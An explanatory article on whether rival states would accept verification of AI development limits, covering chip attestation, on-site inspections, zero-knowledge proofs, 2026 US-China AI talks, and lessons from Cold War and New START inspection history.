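# Would rival states accept the verification of AI agreements? Chips, inspections and cryptographic proofs

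## What are rival states being asked to accept?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have relied on it for decades. No treaty yet caps the development of advanced AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states might verify one. They did so because of a long-standing concern that a state that holds back while a rival presses on may end up weaker. States may therefore refuse any limit they cannot trust others to observe, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

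Verification requires the *host state*, whose chips, sites or models are checked, to let the *inspecting state* learn things the host would rather keep secret. Under a reciprocal agreement, each party is both host and inspector. A host may reject even a perfectly effective method if it exposes too much, and may welcome one that would detect no violations. Whether states would accept a method is therefore a separate question from whether it works, and the answer often depends on practical details such as who makes the equipment and who holds its secret keys.

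### One rule, checked three ways

A simple agreement might forbid anyone from training an AI model with more than, say, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses a cap of this kind and puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues leave the question of whether a cap would make anyone safer to separate analysis.

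Developers train large models on AI chips, specialised processors that a data centre links together by the thousand. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might sustain 40 per cent of that in a training run. Ten thousand such chips would reach the cap in about 290 days, and a hundred thousand in about 29. To enforce the rule, an inspecting state needs to know how many chips the host has, how long they ran and what they were running. The last of these is the hardest to establish, because a data centre that serves a finished model to millions of customers also performs an enormous number of operations, and the cap does not apply to those.

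One way is to build the check into the chip. During manufacture, the maker fixes a secret key in a small protected part of the chip called the *root of trust*. Every other security claim about the chip depends on this part. When the chip starts up, the root of trust allows only control software with a valid digital signature to run, which is called secure boot. The control software could then log how many operations the chip performs for each job and sign the log with the chip's key. The inspecting state can remotely check the signature against the maker's register of genuine chips and add up the totals for each job. A signed message from a chip that identifies the chip or its software is called a *remote attestation*.

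Some of this technology is already common because ordinary customers want it for cybersecurity. The part a treaty would need is less mature. A host could split one training run into many innocent-looking jobs or disguise training as something else. Baker and colleagues list checking workloads despite such obfuscation as an open research problem. They add that chips with poor security might need to be replaced.

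An *on-site inspection*, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a declared or suspected site, requires less new technology. The host declares its data centres and the chips in each. Inspectors count the machines, read serial numbers and open a sample to check whether the chips are of the declared type. Sometimes the count is enough. Two thousand of the chips described above, running at full capacity for a year, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a site of that size could not breach the cap within the year. A site with a hundred thousand chips could breach it in a month, but whether it does depends on how the chips are used, which inspectors can't learn from a count. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that for inspections to detect a forbidden training run, the chips would probably have to keep activity logs, which would bring back much of the first method.

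Their list of possible inspections also includes chip factories, where inspectors could count chips at the source, and AI developers, where they could interview staff, audit documents and perhaps review code. A chip count reveals the size of a site, but a code review could reveal what the host most wants to protect. Hosts protect themselves through *managed access*, rules that let them shroud equipment, limit the inspectors' routes or restrict measurements. For example, a host might let inspectors photograph serial numbers but keep the network equipment covered.

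Cryptographic proofs require no visits. While training the model, the host publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the training record (the data, the successive versions of the model and the steps between them). The string doesn't disclose the record, but the two will no longer match if the host later alters the record. After training, the host produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the committed record describes a valid training run that ended in the finished model and stayed under the cap of 10²⁶ operations. The verifier would learn nothing about the data, the code or the model.

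Producing such a proof has generally taken many times as much computing as the work it covers, which is a serious obstacle for a training run that already fills a data centre. Other schemes need less computing but replace some of the mathematics with trust in hardware. Baker and colleagues describe physically secured chips that would re-run parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre, verified by both sides, that could run computations on private data without exposing it.

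None of the three methods does much about chips that the host never declared. A proof covers the record behind the commitment, so it stays valid even if the host does a second run on hidden machines. To find hidden sites, states rely on *national technical means*, which are satellites, signals intelligence and other tools that a state uses without the other side's cooperation. (Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to cover whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence.) Infrared satellites can detect the heat from large data centres, and a state that can measure a site's electricity supply reasonably well can roughly estimate the number of operations performed there. A determined host could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or place the data centre inside a power plant. Because these tools need no consent, they affect acceptance mainly by setting the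 baseline for what else a state requests, such as inspectors or signed logs when its satellites leave it unsure.

The three cooperative methods make different demands on the host:

| | Chip that signs its record | On-site inspection | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the equipment | The chip's designer, which may be a company in a rival state | Either side, by negotiation: instruments, cameras, seals | Each side runs its own software; the host provides the computing power |
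| Who holds the keys | Each chip holds its own; the designer typically holds those that vouch for chips and approve new software | Few keys are involved; electronic seals and cameras may carry some, usually under their supplier's control | The inspecting state needs no secret key; both sides share public parameters, which some schemes generate from secrets that must then disappear |
| What the host gives up | Sole control over its chips, and a log of their use | The location, size and layout of its sites, and whatever else inspectors notice | The proved claim itself, and the cost of proving it |

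A host concerned mostly about secrets would presumably prefer the cryptographic proof. If it were worried about sabotage, it would examine the keys more closely, because whoever can approve new software for a chip can, in principle, approve software that stops the chip from working.

### Authentication and certification

Arms control specialists faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to design instruments to confirm that a nuclear warhead was genuine without revealing how it was built. Any such instrument needs both *authentication*, which assures the inspecting state that its readings are accurate, and *certification*, which assures the host state that it leaks no secrets and does no harm.

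A monitoring box could sit on the cables between the chips in a data centre, read the traffic, as Baker and colleagues' network taps would, and confirm each week that no training run has passed the cap. Both the inspecting state and the host would want to build it, because each has reason to trust the box less when the other has had sole access to it. The inspecting state would also want to deliver it sealed and take it home afterwards to look for tampering. If the host could not build the box, it would want at least to dismantle it before installation. The host would also not want the box to leave, since every secret in the data centre would have passed through it and some might still be in its memory.

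Limiting the box's report to a green or red light makes certification somewhat easier but authentication harder. The host can worry less about leaks, because a single light carries very little information. But the inspecting state has only the light to go on, and a box rigged to show green looks exactly like a genuine one. Raw readings would help the inspecting state spot something odd, but they are what the host wants to keep secret.

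The conflict arises in all three methods, but to different degrees. An American-designed chip in a Chinese data centre might satisfy Washington but alarm Beijing, and a Chinese-designed chip would do the reverse. Under managed access, the sheet that protects a host's network design could also hide a rack of undeclared chips. Zero-knowledge proofs ease the conflict most, because the inspecting state can write its own checking software and run it at home, and only the proof leaves the host's territory. But something still has to link the committed record to the chips that did the work. That is likely to be a device in the host's data centre, and the two states would then face the same conflict over that device.

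Certification guards against more than leaks, because a chip that can report on its work could, with a little more engineering, also refuse to do it. Baker and colleagues, who treat on-chip features as one of six possible layers of verification, urge caution about any mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. They also expect states to be able to get around checks built into chips, or into devices attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about timing. They think that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This forecast assumes that governments want the equipment installed.

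### US-China diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have so far discussed something much more modest. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

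The two sides' wording differs slightly, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese State Council's English text has "AI", although both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House did not define an incident. In mid-November, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

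Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The announced measures require very little of a host state. Each side decides what to report, and since neither has promised to limit anything, there is nothing yet to verify. Some in Washington would like it to stay that way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The dialogue is also strictly bilateral, which excludes Russia and nonaligned states (those outside the US, Chinese and Russian camps), such as India and Brazil.

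Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which is the nearest thing to a rule to come out of the meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is also an awkward starting point for verification, because Harack and colleagues say that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons face severe political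 obstacles, whereas they think rules for data centres are within reach.

As of early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments have announced no limit on AI development and no method of verifying one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Meanwhile, the hardware that any verification method would have to cover is changing. The most advanced American chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said that Chinese orders for it had been few while China tries to build its own chips. If that continues, security features in American designs would cover a shrinking share of the chips an inspecting state would want to check in China.

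## Why have states refused inspections, and what changed their minds?

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union resisted American proposals to send inspectors onto its territory. Then, in December 1987, it signed a treaty that allowed thirty American inspectors to live beside one of its missile factories for thirteen years. Few governments have changed course on inspections so completely, and several of the people involved later explained why, so the case is useful for studying what might persuade a reluctant state to accept verification of an AI agreement. But states refuse inspections for several reasons, often at once, and a concession that addresses one may not address another.

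### Reasons for refusing

A host state may fear that inspectors will help an enemy attack or coerce it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to check that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq obstructed them mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security service that guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discussed the danger to the regime. The danger was real, because the United States was backing his opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Covering some equipment during inspections would have done little to reassure Saddam, who needed some assurance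 about what the United States would do with whatever it learned.

Britain had a milder version of this fear in the early 1930s. The Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. Ministers worried that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

Espionage is a separate worry, since a secret can be worth stealing even if nobody plans an attack. In 1967 West German officials expected the Soviet Union to use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to steal industrial secrets from civilian nuclear plants, according to American archival records cited in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). The officials did not worry about secrets outside the nuclear industry. A state worried about espionage may accept inspectors if they see or record less.

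Inspectors can also report a violation that never happened, or a hostile government can read one into ambiguous data. The usual remedy is a neutral inspectorate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for bilateral ones. It argues that governments find it harder to dismiss such inspectors' findings as political. The Iraqi case is a reason for some caution, since those inspectors worked for the UN.

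Other states object to unequal treatment. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept. Protecting the host's secrets better would not remove this complaint, but reciprocal inspections might.

Some objections are pretexts. A host may cite sovereignty when it is hiding a violation, or when what inspectors found would embarrass its generals. Inspecting states use pretexts too, by demanding access they expect the other side to refuse. According to Coe and Vaynman's online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

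A state's objection to inspections is more likely to be sincere if the state accepts them where the danger it complains of is absent. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. This suggests that its fears about inspections at home were more than a general dislike of inspectors, though it doesn't prove that they were justified.

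### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states run expensive arms races when they could, in principle, agree to keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But this doesn't explain why a state wouldn't remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors see everything.

Their model has a host that might arm and an inspecting state that might respond. Each round goes as follows:

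1. The inspecting state either offers the host a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it chooses whether to pay for a secret arms programme, which has some chance of succeeding in that round.
4. The inspecting state receives a signal. If the host has cheated, the signal shows it with a probability that is higher when the host is open. If the host has complied, the signal never wrongly accuses it.

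Inspectors also learn things besides whether the host is arming, and these may improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. This is the *transparency-security trade-off*. For an agreement to last, monitoring must make detection likely enough that the host does better by complying than by arming in secret (the *transparency requirement*). It must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state does better by keeping the agreement than by exploiting what it has learned (the *security requirement*). The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second sets a maximum, so no agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum.

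In symbols, the host will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is what the host gains by being newly armed instead of caught and punished, k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the surplus the agreement creates, which is the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for complying. The host loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because both sides then know it has, or if it fails but the inspecting state detects it, which happens with probability τ. More monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet. But it also raises the inspecting state's payoff from conflict, and at some point that state would rather fight or race than keep rewarding compliance.

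A much simpler version with invented payoffs shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose each state gets 0 from an arms race and 10 from a working agreement. A host that cheats gets 40 if inspectors miss the cheating and 0 if they catch it. The last two columns give the inspecting state's payoff from exploiting what it learns when the host's sites contain few other secrets and when they contain many.

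| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Host's expected payoff from cheating | Payoff from exploiting: few other secrets | Payoff from exploiting: many other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Annual visits | 60% | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Short-notice visits | 80% | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Anywhere, any time | 95% | 2 | 12 | 25 |

When the host has few other secrets, short-notice visits satisfy both requirements. The host would get 8 by cheating and the inspecting state would get 6 by exploiting what it learns, so both prefer the 10 they get from the agreement. Access anywhere at any time would catch more cheating, but the inspecting state could then get 12 by breaking the agreement, so the host should refuse.

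When the host has many other secrets, no level of monitoring makes the agreement hold. Annual visits are safe for the host but don't deter it from cheating. Short-notice visits deter cheating, but they give the inspecting state a payoff of 14 for breaking the agreement. Side payments don't help either, because the agreement gives the two states a total of 20 to divide, and at every level of monitoring the payoffs they could get by breaking it add up to more than that.

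A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating, because a host that intends to comply may still have good reason to refuse. The model also implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Zero-knowledge proofs are designed to make this kind of monitoring possible. States should also find it easiest to limit things they can count from outside. In 1922 the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see under construction, but reached no agreement on aircraft or armies.

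The model leaves out some of the objections. It omits false accusations, though Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, since even a host that complied might be punished. It also omits resentment at unequal treatment, because it covers only whether an agreement creates a surplus, not how the states divide it. And it assumes that both states want to avoid an arms race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the problem of monitoring matters only once two adversaries are open to a deal in principle, and that today they do not seem to be.

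### Technologies with two uses

The trade-off is less severe in a host country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on most of what inspectors would see. Its severity also depends on the technology, and Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties that matter.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a freighter, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. When they look alike, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect violations. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

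Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies on both properties, and split some into periods, which gave 29 cases. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", and put five cases in it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements on any of these. The main exception, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, had such serious verification problems that Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory.

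Space technology is a useful case because verification became harder over time. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from possible weapons fairly well, and in 1967 the two sides banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to wreck it. In three rounds of talks that ultimately failed, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans had no good way to show that it wasn't one. Inspections might have settled the matter, but satellites now supported much of each side's military, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures inspections required could create an unacceptable risk.

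Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology has few uses and usually sits in isolated facilities, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states could tolerate IAEA inspections. They assigned the ratings themselves, knowing how each negotiation had turned out, so their theory probably appears to fit the history somewhat better than it does. The contrast between satellites and reactors is still persuasive.

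### The Soviet Union says no, 1946 to 1985

Moscow did not always object to inspectors. In 1928 it proposed on-site inspections as part of an arms reduction treaty, at a time when the US government had instructed its own delegates to reject any inspection by foreigners. This account comes from *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history of Soviet policy that two Soviet foreign ministry officials wrote for a UN research institute. They had reason to flatter the new leadership they served, but they are often frank about its predecessors.

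In June 1946 the United States, then the only state with nuclear weapons, proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and inspect for violations, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet Union countered with a proposal to ban making and using atomic weapons completely. It objected to the American plan as unequal, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American superiority. But according to Kokeyev and Androsov, Soviet diplomats also wanted to leave their country free to catch up in atomic research if Washington refused the ban. The Soviet Union therefore rejected the plan at least as much because it wanted the bomb as because it feared inspectors.

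The trade-off fits the next dispute better. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet leadership replied that the United States could use the photographs to aim its nuclear weapons more accurately. American forces were far stronger at the time, and good targeting information might have let them destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. Coe and Vaynman report that a top-secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency described this as Moscow's main concern about inspections.

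Soviet negotiators also accused the West of wanting legalised spying. In the test-ban talks they said that compulsory inspections would collect information unrelated to the ban, "in short, espionage". They did not want foreigners gathering intelligence on Soviet arms while nobody was actually disarming. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed that all states disarm completely within four years, after which inspectors could go wherever they liked. This was logical, because a country without weapons has no military secrets, but it delayed full inspection until a disarmament that few people expected to happen. Kokeyev and Androsov themselves observe that the superpowers then tended to agree on the principles of verification only where they were unlikely to have to apply them.

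The two sides came closest to agreeing on inspections in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, in July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three such visits a year, while the United States and Britain wanted twenty. In late 1962 the Soviet Union also offered to host three automatic seismic stations, which foreign experts could equip and read. The Western side came down to seven visits a year, each covering 500 square kilometres, but also asked for seven stations that inspectors could visit eight times a year, and wanted Britain exempt from hosting any. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three visits.

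Neither number of visits would have done much to catch a cheat. If the instruments had left fifty tremors a year unexplained and inspectors had chosen among them at random, a single secret test would have had a 6 per cent chance of a visit under the Soviet proposal and a 14 per cent chance under the Western one. Four more visits a year would probably not have exposed many more Soviet secrets either. The trade-off explains why the two sides haggled over the number of visits, but it doesn't easily explain why they couldn't compromise on five.

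Older research blames domestic politics for such failures. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because the trade-off rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. Their argument may hold in general, but when the remaining gap is so small, mistrust and domestic politics look like the better explanation. In August 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned all others, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

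For the next two decades the superpowers mostly agreed to limit only what each could observe without inspections. In 1964 they discussed a freeze on strategic missiles, which would have required inspections, and failed to agree. By 1972 they had satellites good enough to count launchers, and the SALT I agreement limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles inside them. The different outcomes are strong evidence for the model, because the two proposals were otherwise similar.

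The Soviet Union had by then reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, so the 1955 argument about a first strike had lost much of its force. Kokeyev and Androsov call the continued refusal of inspections an anachronism. One exception was a 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. It provided for access to the explosion sites, but the United States did not ratify it for years.

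### The Soviet Union says yes, 1986 and 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed eliminating nuclear weapons and said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspections and any other verification measures needed.

The first foreigners to benefit were seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In July 1986 they set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and ran the stations together with Soviet scientists. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the instruments could reveal little. But the project showed that American equipment could operate in a very sensitive region without obvious harm.

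Inspections of military forces were more contentious. In August 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed whether to accept them in the European security talks under way in Stockholm. Coe and Vaynman write that Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, said inspections would let Moscow observe American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions, "all that shame", but the political members outvoted him.

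In September, 35 states adopted the Stockholm Document. It allowed each of them to inspect suspicious military activity on another's territory, and the host could not refuse. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and hosts could keep inspectors away from sensitive points.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. The two sides agreed to destroy almost 2,700 land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and to allow six kinds of on-site inspection. Inspectors first checked the declared numbers at 117 sites on the Soviet side and 32 on the American side, including sites in allied countries. After that, each state could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Because the Soviet side had more sites, the United States had the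 right to about 400 inspections of all kinds and the Soviet Union to about 240. The Soviet Union accepted the imbalance because the same rules applied to both sides.

The permanent monitors went to the factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet monitors went to a plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would go on making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had nearly identical first stages and left the factory in sealed canisters. Opening each canister would have revealed too much about the SS-25, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage through the canister wall. Soviet officials still watched the scanner closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

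Elsewhere, the negotiators managed without inspectors. Either state could ask, up to six times a year, to see the missiles at a base for permitted long-range missiles. The host then had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out for satellites to photograph. The negotiators set verification aside for warheads. The Soviets wanted both sides to destroy the warheads as well as the missiles, but the Americans pointed out that inspectors would have to look inside the containers, exposing the design of the nuclear charge. So the treaty let each state keep its warheads.

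### Why did Moscow change its mind?

Coe and Vaynman argue that both governments came to see the trade-off as mild. Washington first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself and settled for narrower ones. The Soviet Union's secrets had changed little since 1983, but its leaders had come to see them differently. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". He meant weaknesses that threatened the careers of Soviet commanders more than the country's defence. Inspections may even have helped Gorbachev by giving him a better view of his own military industry.

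This evidence supports the model but also exposes a problem with it. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, an analyst can always say after a deal that they must have thought it mild. The Politburo debate reduces this problem because it shows leaders weighing the danger of inspections before they accepted them. But it also shows that it mattered a great deal who those leaders were. Kokeyev and Androsov attribute the change to a new generation of politicians. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has argued in a later book that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leaders, can itself make arms control possible. New leadership is also the explanation that best fits the timing. The earlier talks on these missiles collapsed in late 1983, and a little over two years later Moscow was offering inspections of almost anything.

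Reciprocity clearly helped Grinevsky make his case, but it can't be what changed, because the inspections on offer in 1963 would have been largely reciprocal too. The Soviet Union would probably have insisted on reciprocity under any leader.

Economic need is harder to judge. Independent scholars in the late 1980s estimated that the military took 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output. In the model, a more expensive arms race makes an agreement more valuable, so both states will accept more risk to get one. If the agreement in the earlier example were worth 15 to each state instead of 10, with the other numbers unchanged, short-notice visits would work even where the sites held many other secrets. Economic pressure and the trade-off are therefore largely compatible explanations. But the military burden had been heavy for years before 1985, and it does not explain why Moscow accepted inspections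 in particular, since many other agreements would have saved money.

Better verification techniques probably mattered less to the decision to accept inspections in principle than to the final treaty text. Soviet negotiators at one point offered to let inspectors inside the missile factories, when the Americans were asking only to station them at the gates. Some of these offers may have been bluffs. But once both sides were serious, they needed a way to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 in a sealed canister, and without a scanner that could do this, the issue could have prevented a treaty.

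Most plausibly, new leaders under economic strain decided that many of their military's secrets were not worth keeping, and engineers then found ways to protect most of the rest. Because this is a single case in which so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

### From missiles to data centres

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that only the inner workings of a military AI system would reveal its purpose, and that states will refuse to show them because similar software will run in many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, but states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

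Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He argues that with enough preparation, worries about secrecy could fall to levels that states accepted in nuclear arms control, where the superpowers disclosed even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The preparation would have to include secure methods for checking AI chips without exposing their data, and these methods still needed research when he wrote.

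The disagreement is partly about what an agreement would limit. Vaynman and Volpe consider military applications, while Baker considers the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. A cap on computation resembles the SALT I limit on silos, because in both cases states limit something they can count when they can't easily inspect what they care about. But a silo holds one missile, whereas a data centre may run work for thousands of customers, some of them military, and counting chips would not show which of that work is training.

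Most of the weapons that INF inspectors saw were about to be destroyed, which made their secrets less valuable. Under an AI agreement, inspectors or instruments would enter data centres that the host planned to keep using. The factory at Votkinsk is a closer parallel, because it stayed in operation while inspectors used a scanner at its gate to check one narrow fact about each missile. Whether a check on a data centre could be equally narrow is a technical question that the Soviet case doesn't settle.

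Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. Moscow accepted seismic stations, then troop inspections, then the INF Treaty. In 1991 it agreed in the START treaty to inspections of its long-range missiles, which mattered more to it. (Russia has since suspended inspections under New START, a successor to that treaty.) AI may not allow time for such gradual steps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the rules that chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work.

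The history of the Votkinsk scanner suggests that it helps to start developing monitoring tools early. In late 1983, just after the talks had broken down and when an agreement seemed remote, the Pentagon asked an American weapons laboratory for ways to monitor missile factories. By the time Gorbachev was ready to sign an agreement, the laboratory had built a full-scale demonstration site.

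## Why did Russia suspend New START inspections, and what would it accept now?

By the 2010s, inspections between Washington and Moscow had become routine. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that came into force in February 2011, each side could visit the other's bases 18 times a year. The two countries paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia later gave many reasons for keeping American inspectors out, but it did not complain that the procedures revealed too much. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a host state withdrew its consent to inspections it had accepted for years.

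### How the inspections worked

The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying 1,550 warheads in total. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

Under New START, each side gave the other a database of its forces twice a year, including the number of warheads at each base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side notified the other when one moved or changed status. The inspecting state therefore had a current list of what it should find at each base, and could send people to check it.

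Ten of the 18 yearly inspections were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). According to the department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host of a Type One inspection declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like.

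Checking one missile per visit could still reveal cheating. If one missile in ten had carried an undeclared extra warhead, a single random pick would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and ten picks in a year a 65 per cent chance. The previous START treaty had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that some New START visits gathered information that had once required two visits, and that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect.

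By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, about six a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). All the inspections took place before the pandemic pause. Nine years of full quotas would come to 324, so both sides must have used nearly every visit they were allowed. Russia evidently found the inspections worthwhile, at least while it could carry out its own.

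### How they ended

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington broke off its wider talks with Moscow on nuclear stability. In June the United States decided not to renew the pandemic pause in inspections, and on 8 August it gave notice of one. Russia responded the same day by exempting all its sites from inspection. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that the notice had triggered the decision and looked like "an outright provocation" (JURIST, *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US*, 2022). The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States argued that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites, not a whole country.

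In November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, a step the treaty does not provide for. A week later Russia stopped sending notifications and data.

The United States called the suspension invalid and retaliated in stages. It withheld its own data update in March. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing data from missile test flights, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits and kept announcing missile launches under a separate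 1988 agreement.

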